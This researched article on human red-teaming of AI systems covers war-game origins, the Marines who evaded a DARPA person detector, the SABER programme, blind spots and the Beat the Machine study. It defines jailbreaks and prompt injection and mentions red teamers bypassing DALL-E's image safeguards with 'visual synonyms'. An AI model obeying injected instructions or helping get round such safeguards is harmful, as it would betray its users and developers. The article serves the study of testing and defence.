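# Human red-teaming of AI systems: how adaptive human opponents expose blind spots

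## What is human red-teaming of an AI system?

Human red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, within agreed rules. The testers may work for the system's developer or an outside organisation, or they may be volunteers at a public event. They may try to get a chatbot to give an answer that its developer trained it to withhold, or try to walk up to a robot undetected, as eight Marines did in an exercise run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Testers choose each new attempt based on how the system responded to earlier ones, which is not possible with a list of prepared test questions.

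The term "red-teaming" comes from war games, and the practice spread to AI from computer security. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates OpenAI's use of outside red teams to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It also cites a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that applied the term to any organised search for an AI system's weak points, often with the developer's help. That definition is broad enough to cover several activities with different purposes.

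### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

A spam filter makes a simple example of how developers normally test a model. Suppose they collect 10,000 emails that people have already labelled as spam or as wanted mail. They use 8,000 of these as the training set: a program adjusts the filter, over and over, until its verdicts mostly agree with the labels. The other 2,000 form the test set, which the developers keep out of training so that the filter cannot score well by memorising. After training they run the filter over the test set and take an average. If n is the number of test emails, f(x) the filter's verdict on email x, and y the correct label for that email, then

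accuracy = (number of test emails for which f(x) = y) / n

and a filter that gets 1,960 of the 2,000 right scores 98%. The 2,000 emails are a *static test set*, a collection of test inputs that the testers fix before they test the system. A benchmark is a standardised test of this sort, which many developers run on their own systems so that they can compare scores.

The 40 errors may be unrelated, or they may all be messages of one kind, such as adverts whose text is inside a picture. The average is 98% in both cases. Someone who only receives email would hardly notice the difference, but a spammer who learned that the errors were all picture adverts would send nothing else.

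Now suppose a tester's job is to get one advert through the filter. The filter blocks the first version. The tester removes the link, and the filter blocks it again. The tester then rewrites the sales pitch as a note from a colleague, and it gets through. The tester wrote the third message in response to what happened to the first two, whereas the emails in the test set stay the same whatever the filter does. An attacker who changes approach in response to how the system behaves or how its owners defend it is an *adaptive adversary*. The test score measures the filter's performance on typical mail, while the tester is looking for the worst case.

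The tester may have found a *blind spot*, a kind of input on which a system fails, usually with confidence, and which its developers have not noticed. Here, the filter fails with confidence because it rates the disguised advert as almost certainly wanted mail, so nothing prompts a person to check. One common source of blind spots is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Spam changes from year to year anyway, but a spammer who studies the filter produces the shift on purpose.

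Developers can use the tester's findings for *adversarial training*, which means training a system on attacks found against it so that it resists them. For the spam filter, they would label the disguised adverts as spam and train on those too. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep looking for new failures and developers keep patching them.

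### From war games to chatbots

During the Cold War, Western militaries called their own side blue in war games and the opposing side red, after the flags of the communist states. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, credits the US military with popularising the use of designated enemy teams to expose weaknesses in a strategy before a real adversary did. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes the origin of red teaming as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking rather than a technical protocol.

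Millennium Challenge 2002 showed what a free opponent can do to a plan, and what organisers may then do to the opponent. US Joint Forces Command ran the experiment from 24 July to 15 August 2002 at a cost of $250 million. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations, some with real ships and aircraft and some in computer simulations. The command wanted to assess a concept it called Rapid Decisive Operations, in which a well-informed and well-connected American force ("Blue") would quickly defeat a regional enemy ("Red"). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red's forces.

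Van Riper avoided the kind of war in which Blue's technology counted most. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* recounts that he passed orders by motorcycle messenger and light signal, which left Blue fewer transmissions to intercept. When the simulated American fleet came close to shore, he attacked it, by his account mostly with cruise missiles, and sank much of it. The organisers refloated the ships and continued the exercise.

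General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, explained why at a Pentagon briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said that one can stop, reset and rerun a pure simulation, but here live troops were waiting and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He also doubted that the sinking was a fair result. Peacetime shipping lanes had kept the real ships near the coast, and the software had moved the simulated fleet to match, which put Blue's ships in plain view of the shore. The Navy would otherwise have kept them over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the systems kept firing at civilian traffic.

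Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), makes at least part of the excuse about the software look weaker. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare had assessed the damage. After it emerged that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles, which reduced the losses by only one cruiser. This does not answer Kernan's point about where the ships were. The controllers counted only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that they had derived that figure from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

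The controllers then restricted Red. They would not let Van Riper use chemical weapons on the landing area. Kernan said a real force would have waited or landed elsewhere, but this one did not have time. They also told Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn off the remaining units if that did not clear a path. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. From then on, Van Riper wrote, Blue was "no longer facing a thinking and adaptive enemy commander". According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that collects declassified documents, Van Riper called the exercise "rigged" in the press that year, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of his report. Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but said he regretted having promised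 "free play".

Both men had a point. Some of what a red team finds may be a product of the test set-up, as the fleet's position was. And if the organisers choose the opponent's moves, beating that opponent is poor evidence of success against a real one. The trouble extended beyond this exercise. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the department's record in using red teams "mixed at best".

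Penetration testing in computer security is a narrower version of the same idea. Authorised experts simulate an attack on a network or program so that its owners can fix the weaknesses before a real attack. When AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming", its meaning changed again. CSET (2024), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sent staff to that year's DEF CON, a large hacker conference. They found that people in AI mostly meant typing inputs into a language model to provoke bad outputs, while security specialists still meant breaking into networks. Typing inputs into a model doesn't test the servers and software around it, so a company can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature. They found the term's meaning so unsettled that presenting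 red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

### The vocabulary of attacks on language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to an input, called the prompt. Two kinds of attack on these models appear often in the literature. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user gives a model to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by breaking a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. A *prompt injection* is an attacker's instruction, often hidden in an email, file or web page, that a model follows against the wishes of its user, who is usually the victim. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model is an agent, a system that can send messages or change files by itself.

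Before a red team starts, it needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. For the spam filter, the threat model might be that the attacker learns only whether a message arrived, can open as many new accounts as needed, and wants the recipient to click. Ahmad and colleagues summarize this as a question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The threat model should also cover which version of the system the testers can access. Testers who get an early version of a model without its safeguards can learn what it is capable of, but their findings may be out of date by release. Testers who get the finished product test what users will use, but sometimes only after its release.

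The result is usually reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured per attempt, per tester or per scenario. Suppose ten testers each make 100 attempts on a chatbot, spread over five scenarios that each cover a forbidden topic, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts work. The rate is 2% per attempt. If eight of the ten testers succeeded at least once, it is 80% per tester, and if the successes fall under three of the five scenarios, it is 60% per scenario.

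In *automated red-teaming*, a program, often another AI model, carries out the same search for failures. The two methods can easily be combined: people may write the first few dozen attacks and have a program produce thousands of variants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the current state of the art as a combination of automated and manual attacks.

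### What red-teaming adds to benchmarks

Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks to decide whether to release a model, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to worry about this. Benchmarks saturate, which means that most models score near the top and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Test questions leak into training data and inflate the results. Models increasingly identify a task as a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A benchmark also covers only the uses its makers thought of, so it is a poor guide to new ones.

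Bengio and colleagues argue that red teams have the advantage of being able to tailor the evaluation to the system being tested. A red team can devise inputs to bring out a model's worst behaviour or to explore how a criminal might use it, and it can follow up a strange answer that no benchmark would have recorded as a failure. A chemist on the team can judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI in real use, argues that members of the public with no training in attacking AI systems may notice failures in their own language or culture that experts would not anticipate.

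The flexibility of red-teaming makes its results harder to compare than benchmark scores, because two red teams may test two models in quite different ways, while every model answers the same benchmark questions. Bengio and colleagues add that red teams may need special access and may overlook whole classes of risk, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. They see red-teaming as a supplement to benchmarks and a poor replacement for them.

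### Three aims under one name

People who say they are red-teaming a model may have any of three goals. The first is to discover failures that nobody anticipated. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing the speech function of OpenAI's GPT-4o found cases in which it replied in an imitation of the user's voice. It would have been hard to write a test for this in advance, because someone would first have had to think of it. Discovering such failures calls for testers with varied backgrounds and loose instructions.

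In stress-testing, the developer has already built a safeguard, knows what it should stop, and wants to find out whether a determined person can get round it. One success is enough to show a flaw in the safeguard. For example, OpenAI had defences against sexually explicit pictures in its DALL-E image generators, and red teamers got past them with "visual synonyms", in effect descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

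One successful attack is not enough to estimate how often a system fails. Language models generate outputs partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a bad output once and then acceptable ones fifty times. In 2023, the organisers of the public red-teaming event at DEF CON asked participants for single prompts that drew unwanted responses from several models. In 2024 they concentrated on one model and, according to CSET, required participants to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, meaning outputs that significantly violated the published description of how the model should behave. Proving this requires running each prompt many times, a tedious task that is easy to automate.

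The aims support one another. OpenAI turns some of its red teamers' discoveries into automated tests, adding them to a static test set that it can run on later models. But the aims also require testers to spend their time differently. Someone looking for new failures should record an attack that works and move on, while someone estimating how often it works has to keep repeating it.

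## What happened when Marines tried to reach a robot undetected?

The robot was an early prototype from Squad X, a group of DARPA projects to give infantry on foot the kind of battlefield information that vehicle and aircraft crews already had. DARPA launched the first of these projects, Squad X Core Technologies (SXCT), in 2015. *SXCT*, the project's web page, lists four areas of work: more precise weapons, disruption of enemy communications and drones, navigation without GPS, and "squad sensing". Squad sensing meant detecting possible threats quickly enough to help soldiers moving at walking pace. A robot that warned a squad of people approaching would be one way to do this.

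People are harder to detect automatically than vehicles. A tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon, according to Phil Root, an Army officer who managed Squad X and later became deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. Root said this to Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, who described the exercise in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

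Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to give it examples of people to learn from. On the seventh day, they played a game. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines started from a long way off. Any Marine who touched the robot before it detected them would win. "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected," Root recalled.

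Two of the eight Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole time. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind the branches. His smile was about all that anyone could see, according to the passage of the book reproduced in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. The press reports of the book don't describe what the other three did.

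### One man's recollection

Nearly everything known about the exercise comes from Root, through Scharre's book. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, posted extracts on Twitter in January 2023, a month before publication. News sites based their articles on those extracts, so their agreement on the main facts is not independent confirmation. Some details changed in the retelling. WashU (2023), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, gives a week of training and a distance of 300 yards, but these differences are minor.

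It is less clear who devised the game. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) credits the Marines, but Root's comment, "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen", sounds as if he set the game up, or at least approved it. If the Marines thought of it, DARPA may not have planned to try the prototype against a thinking opponent. In both versions the Marines chose how to approach, which made the game a test by adaptive adversaries.

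DARPA has confirmed part of the story. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the passage appeared to refer to an early prototype test within Squad X Core Technologies, a project intended to help squads by "detecting approaching people". The spokesperson, who had not read the book, did not comment on the somersaults or the box and did not give a date. The project began in 2015, and by November 2018 DARPA was reporting on a follow-on programme, Squad X Experimentation, so the test was probably in the second half of the 2010s.

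DARPA does not seem to have published a test report, and its news releases about Squad X leave the game out. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) covers a week of trials at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in California. In it, Root said the robots allowed a squad to complete a mission that would normally take a platoon, a unit several times larger. This is compatible with the traffic-circle story. The Marines at Twentynine Palms were using the robots and had no reason to hide from them, and a system that helps its users can still be easy for an opponent to get past. In DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, who advised the programme, valued the trials for showing Marines what the technology could do "and, more specifically, what it can't do".

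### What the disguises changed

"The AI had been trained to detect humans walking," Scharre wrote in a passage that Futurism quotes, and it had not learned from people who somersaulted, hid in a box or dressed as a tree. He added that a human would easily have seen through these tricks. His explanation fits the facts, but nobody has published the detector's outputs, so what follows about each method is an inference.

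The somersaulting Marines' whole bodies were in view for 300 metres, but they lacked the shape that all the walking examples shared, with a head above a torso above two legs swinging in a regular stride. A detector that had learned to associate "person" with that shape would find little of it in a body rolling along the ground.

The cardboard box, by contrast, covered most or all of two bodies, leaving little in view but a moving box. A human guard can infer a person from the movement alone, because boxes don't normally cross roads by themselves. Six days of examples of walking Marines would not have trained the detector to connect a moving box with a person.

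The Marine disguised as a fir tree used branches to cover his limbs and break up his outline, as ordinary camouflage does, but his face was partly visible and he was still walking. If the detector had relied mainly on gait, it might have caught him. It missed him, which suggests that it depended at least partly on the outline of the body, though one Marine is little evidence.

Stone's article, *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, does not make clear what sensors the prototype carried. Root described to Stone a fuller Squad X system that combined infrared scans, motion detection, a still image and any weapon it had found, and presented them to the soldier as grounds for treating someone as a threat. Developers had also trained it to prioritize doors and windows, since people come out of them. A somersaulting Marine is as warm as a walking one, and a moving box should set off a simple motion detector.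 If the prototype in the traffic circle had infrared and motion sensors, it must have detected something approaching and then failed to classify it as a person. If it had only a camera, the later system may have fixed some of these failures.

### Why more walking Marines would not have revealed the problem

Even a carefully chosen test set from the six days' recordings would have contained only people walking. The developers could sensibly have held back the whole sixth day to check that the detector coped with different light, or every recording of two Marines to check that it had not merely learned to recognise the others.

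The arithmetic is simple. Call the share of test recordings that show approaches of kind k w(k), and the share of those approaches that the robot detects d(k). Then

overall detection rate = the sum, over all kinds k, of w(k) × d(k)

As an illustration, if the robot detected 98% of walking people and no somersaulting ones, its overall detection rate would be 98% on recordings that showed only walking. If one recording in every thousand showed a somersault instead, the rate would be 97.9%, and the developers would probably not notice the difference. In the traffic circle, the Marines chose how to approach, so they could use only the kinds of approach for which d(k) was close to zero. The overall rate fell to zero even though the detector was the same.

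People do not usually somersault towards robots, so a developer collecting realistic examples would have had little reason to record anyone doing it. The Marines had a reason to try it because they wanted to win. They had also spent up to six days around the robot. It is not known whether they could see what it detected during that time, so they may have worked out its weaknesses gradually or simply guessed well.

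### What the result leaves open

All eight Marines reached the robot undetected, but the press accounts give no detection rate for ordinary approaches. The obvious comparison would have been to have eight Marines walk upright to the same robot on the same day. If it had detected all of them, the disguises would clearly have been responsible for the earlier result. If it had detected only three, the test would mainly have shown that the prototype was poor at detecting anyone outdoors, and the Marines might not have needed to somersault.

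There were also at most six separate attempts, if the two Marines who somersaulted count as one and the two who shared a box count as another. A detector that caught 39% of such approaches would still miss six in a row about one time in twenty. The result therefore shows that the detector was not good at catching these disguises, but it might sometimes have caught them.

The robot's false alarm rate is also unknown. Every detector has a threshold, the level of confidence at which it reports a person. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised people, but it also produces more reports of dogs, bushes and passing rubbish, and soldiers soon ignore a robot that raises the alarm every few minutes. The developers may have set the threshold high to avoid this. If so, lowering it might have exposed the man behind the fir tree, but with an unknown number of extra false alarms. It is also unclear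 what counted as detection. If the robot registered a "moving object" without labelling it a person, that may have counted as a miss, even though the report could still have been useful to a soldier.

There is also no account of a rematch. The developers could have used the somersaults and boxes for adversarial training, then asked the same eight Marines to try again. That would have shown whether the Marines could find new tricks as easily as the first ones. The DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that "in the next experiment" the team demonstrated detection that exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. This is some evidence that the prototype improved, but the spokesperson gave no figures and did not say whether anyone in that experiment was trying to avoid detection.

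Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not indicate what systems could do in 2023. He also concluded more broadly that algorithms are brittle and "there will always be these edge cases", which matters more to armed forces than to most users because their opponents keep changing their methods. The point about armed forces is hard to dispute, but one afternoon with an early prototype cannot support the word "always". A detector trained on a much wider range of human movement, with heat and motion sensors, might leave an opponent with far fewer options. Still, the Marines apparently succeeded without access to the detector's internal workings and with no equipment beyond a box and a tree.

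### Disguise since then, and DARPA's SABER programme

Researchers who study how to fool detectors in the physical world have mostly used more elaborate methods. A common one is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a model miss or mislabel an object. DARPA's *SABER* lists patches among the theoretical risks that research has confirmed, but says researchers usually test such attacks in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that in most demonstrations the researchers also had complete control over the data and access to the model's internal workings. These results show what a well-informed attacker can do in good conditions, but not how often a disguised person would get past a current military detector in the field. DARPA regards the operational risk as largely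 unknown.

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is DARPA's attempt to measure it. The programme is to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI systems and test it on self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Its manager, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the AI model, when an opponent can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The box and the fir tree were attacks on the surroundings in this sense.

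Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented the design to prospective contractors. The red team may combine physical attacks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the AI fails as a result; a hack that only shuts the vehicle down is out of scope. The opposing "blue teams" supply the vehicles and drones and give the red team access to them. One nine-month exercise covers ground vehicles and another covers drones, each with four experiments, at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team therefore has time to learn from one experiment and improve its attacks before the next. As far as anyone has reported, the Marines did not have that time.

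The scoring supplies the comparison that the traffic-circle story lacks. For ground vehicles, B is the average speed at which the vehicle drives itself when nobody interferes, and N is its average speed under attack. The first component of the score is P = N / B, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.4, and a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and the cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The red team's effectiveness is then

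R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

where the three weights θP, θT and θC add up to one. Bastian's targets are increases in R over the first experiment of 10%, 20% and 40% in the second, third and fourth.

The formula should include time and cost, because a cheap attack that anyone can prepare in a few minutes is a greater practical threat than an equally damaging one that takes a laboratory six months. A cardboard box would do very well on both measures. But including them also means that R can rise while the damage stays the same, so readers of the eventual results will need to see P separately. For example, with equal weights, P at 0.4, T at 0.6 and C at 0.4, R is about 2.14. If the team halves the preparation time for the same attack, R rises 27% to about 2.73. That would meet the target for the third experiment, even though the vehicle is no slower than before.

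The drone version of the formula has a more basic problem, at least in Bastian's slides, where B is the rate at which drones complete their missions but N is labeled the mission failure rate. A more damaging attack would then raise P and lower the red team's score. The formula makes sense only if N is the success rate under attack, which is probably what Bastian meant.

The work is still at an early stage, and no results appear to be public yet. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems received contracts in February 2026, worth $4.7 million and $3.9 million according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA planned four months of preparation before the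 first exercise, so if that period began with the February contracts, the trials on ground vehicles would have started around the middle of 2026.

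## Why can a system pass its tests and still have blind spots?

As the spam filter example showed, a system can have a good average score and still fail on nearly every input of a certain kind. The chance that a test misses that kind of input depends on how rare it is and who chooses the test inputs.

### Average error and worst-case error

For each email x that the spam filter might receive, let e(x) be 1 if the filter's verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let D(x) be the probability that an email drawn in the same way as the test set turns out to be x. The average error is the sum, over all possible emails, of each email's probability multiplied by its error:

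average error = Σx D(x) × e(x)

Nobody can check every possible email, so developers estimate this from the test set. For the filter with 98% accuracy, the estimate is 2%.

Now let A be the set of emails that an opponent is able to send. The worst-case error is the largest error on any email in that set:

worst-case error = max e(x), over all x in A

This formula does not contain D(x), so an email's rarity does not affect the result. An email that makes up a billionth of ordinary mail counts as much as the most common newsletter, as long as the opponent can send it.

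Taken literally, this measure is crude because a single mistake anywhere in A makes the worst-case error 1, and almost every useful filter makes at least one. The threat model helps by limiting A. A spammer's advert still has to be readable and sell something, so a blank message doesn't count. Grouping emails into kinds also helps. If e(k) is the share of emails of kind k that the filter gets wrong, the worst-case error becomes the highest e(k) among the kinds the opponent can produce.

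### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the filter always fails on one kind of email, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the emails from which the developers draw their test set. The chance that a single test email is of some other kind is 0.99999. The chance that all 10,000 emails in a test are of other kinds is

0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so the test misses the failing kind completely about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including even one example, the developers would need about 300,000 labelled emails. One example might not help them much either. With an average error of 2%, it would be one of about 6,000 errors, and nothing would mark it as part of a pattern.

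A spammer who knows which kind of email the filter misses can send only that kind, and all of that spammer's mail will get through. Finding that kind by sending emails at random would take 100,000 attempts on average, so adversaries have no advantage if they search blindly. Their advantage comes from having ideas about what might fool a filter and learning from each message it blocks.

Medicine has a rule of thumb for judging a record with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They took this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything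 alright?*

The derivation is short. If p is the true probability of a failure, the probability of n independent trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

where the last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If p were any larger than 3/n, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

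A filter that handled all 10,000 test emails correctly could therefore have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. That is thirty times the rate in the example, so even a perfect score would not rule out the existence of a kind of email that the filter gets wrong.

The rule also requires independent trials with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, and this condition matters more here than the size of the test. Emails that developers draw at random from one stream of mail roughly meet it, but a spammer's emails do not, because the spammer writes each one in response to what happened to the last and keeps using whatever works. Similarly, if a surgeon operates on 300 healthy young patients without a death, the rule supports an upper limit of 1% on the death rate for similar patients, but it gives no limit for frail patients in their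 eighties. A test of a million emails without an error would lower the limit to 3 in a million for ordinary mail, but it would set no limit for mail from someone trying to get through.

### Where blind spots come from

The simplest cause is that nobody collected the relevant examples. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) write in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* that confident errors typically come from a mismatch between a model's training data and the cases it is later used on. For example, the robot's developers had recordings of Marines walking but none of Marines in a box.

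Collecting a few examples of an unusual case may not be enough for a system to learn it. Foster Provost, a data scientist at New York University, notes in his slides that machine learning favours larger subpopulations (*So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, 2017). If 3 of 8,000 training emails are of an unusual kind, getting all three wrong lowers an email filter's training accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points. A training program that minimises total error may reduce it more by improving slightly on the other 7,997.

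Some gaps also persist after release. When a program misses a page of hate speech, often nobody tells the developers, so the page never enters the training data as an example of hate speech and the next version may well miss similar pages. Missed card fraud is easier to learn from because the customer usually complains, which gives the bank a new labelled example.

Another cause is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose developers collect 1,000 pages of hate speech, 950 of them from forums that run on the same software, while few of their harmless pages come from such forums. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, could catch 95% of the hate speech by recognising the page layout, without using the text. It would do equally well on the test set, because the developers drew the test pages from the same collection.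 But it would miss the same hate speech on an ordinary blog and flag a cookery forum that used the software. Testing on more pages from the collection would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on those too.

Provost suggests a way to look for such features. For any single decision, the developers look for the smallest set of evidence whose removal would have changed the model's decision. In his example, a woman saw an advert for Pottery Barn, a furniture chain. The model had picked her because she had visited five websites, including those of a dining table showroom, a furniture seller and the television talent show *American Idol*. The furniture sites make sense, but although visiting the talent show's site may predict an interest in furniture among the people in that data, it is hard to see why it would keep doing so. The method works only on decisions that somebody thinks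 to examine, so it can't by itself find kinds of input that are missing from the collection.

The people who test a system may also share its developers' assumptions, often because they are the same people. Panos Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that models operate on a "closed world" assumption, in which the data at hand stand for the whole world, and that most performance metrics share this defect. For a system that detects misconduct in financial institutions, the existing data contained only cases that someone had already caught, so his group asked independent analysts to come up with cases that nobody had caught yet or that people might not anticipate.

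Even the test labels can be wrong if the labelers share the developers' assumptions. Suppose the developers' definition of hate speech covers only race and religion, and they give it to the people who label the test pages. The labelers then mark a page that attacks people with dwarfism as "acceptable", the classifier does the same, and the test counts this as a correct answer. A larger test would count more of these errors as correct. Only someone with a different idea of hate speech would notice them, which is one reason to recruit outside testers. Outsiders may add less if they have the same background as the developers.

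### Accidental shift and deliberate shift

Distribution shift can expose any of these weaknesses, but it matters a great deal whether anyone is choosing the shift. Suppose the spam filter gets 1% of ordinary emails wrong and 90% of picture adverts wrong, and picture adverts make up 1% of test emails. Its average error is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.89%

If picture adverts become fashionable and grow to 5% of mail, the average error rises to 5.45%. This shift is accidental, because the advertisers did not adopt pictures to get past this filter. The developers can label a sample of recent mail, see that the error has nearly tripled and train the filter on the new examples.

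Like the robot's overall detection rate, the filter's average error depends on the share of each kind of input. An accidental shift in those shares is unrelated to the filter's errors and may even lower the average. But a spammer who has discovered the weakness sends only picture adverts, so the average error on that spammer's mail equals the worst-case error of 90%.

If the shift was accidental, fixing how the filter handles picture adverts mostly solves the problem, but if it was deliberate, the spammer then looks for the kind of email with the next highest error. Some cases fall in between. The sender of a legitimate newsletter may reword the subject line until the filter lets it through, which moves the mail towards the filter's errors even though the sender means no harm.

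### Beat the Machine: paying people to find confident errors

Researchers often divide a model's errors by how confident the model was. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains this with photographs of cats. A *known unknown* is a photo that the model is uncertain about, so the developers can ask a person to check it. If the model is confident about a photo but wrong, that case is an *unknown unknown*.

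In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid members of the public to find unknown unknowns. Their main example was a classifier that gave web pages a "hate score" so that companies could keep their adverts away from hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of hate pages and 95% of harmless pages, someone inspecting pages at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find one hate page that it had missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

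To save effort, teams often have people check the cases the model is least certain about. Attenberg and colleagues point out that this concentrates on known unknowns and steers checkers away from confident errors. Hate speech poses a further difficulty because it is rare. Nearly every page without familiar warning signs is harmless, so a classifier that has learned this will tend to rate an unfamiliar kind of hate page as harmless with high confidence.

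The researchers needed several attempts to design the game. At first they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. They paid 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error, once trusted human judges had labelled the page. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, and in the meantime the workers could not tell how well they were doing. The researchers therefore showed the classification immediately and awarded provisional points until the judges confirmed the error.

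This created a new problem, because players found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier had flagged than hate pages that it had missed. Some submitted random web addresses and claimed the classifier was wrong about all of them. The researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly. They also made the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Players could also earn a small bonus for a page that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence.

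For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample. The researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages at random from each, which finds more errors than giving every page the same chance of being picked. They ran the comparison on the hate speech classifier and on an adult content classifier.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the stratified sample | Errors among pages that players submitted |
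|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because players saw how the classifier labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it. They could discard failed attempts, while the students had to count every page they received. A fair comparison of effort would also include the pages that players tried and dropped, or the time each group spent. Attenberg and colleagues note that the students would have found more errors if they had checked only low-confidence pages.

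The severity of the errors is better evidence. In 25% of the errors that players found, the classifier had rated the page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the stratified sample were near misses that the classifier had rated with low confidence. Sampling more heavily from the low-confidence bands would have raised the students' error rate but made this difference in severity larger.

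To check whether the players had found isolated oddities or whole kinds of page that the classifier missed, the researchers trained a new model on some of the players' finds and tested it on the rest. It did fairly well, so the pages must have had something in common. A model trained on some of the students' finds did less well on their other finds. Each model also did poorly on the other group's pages, which suggests that the two methods had found different types of error. The players' pages may have been similar partly because the players searched in similar ways, for instance by returning to a site that had already earned them money, but a cluster of similar pages that the classifier misses is still a blind spot.

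The researchers developed the game further in a 2015 journal article. By then, according to Provost's slides, a player earned $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent for a case it could already handle. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes the reward as favouring confident mistakes from diverse web addresses. Rewarding diversity is sensible because otherwise a player who had found one trick could collect the full bonus for it repeatedly.

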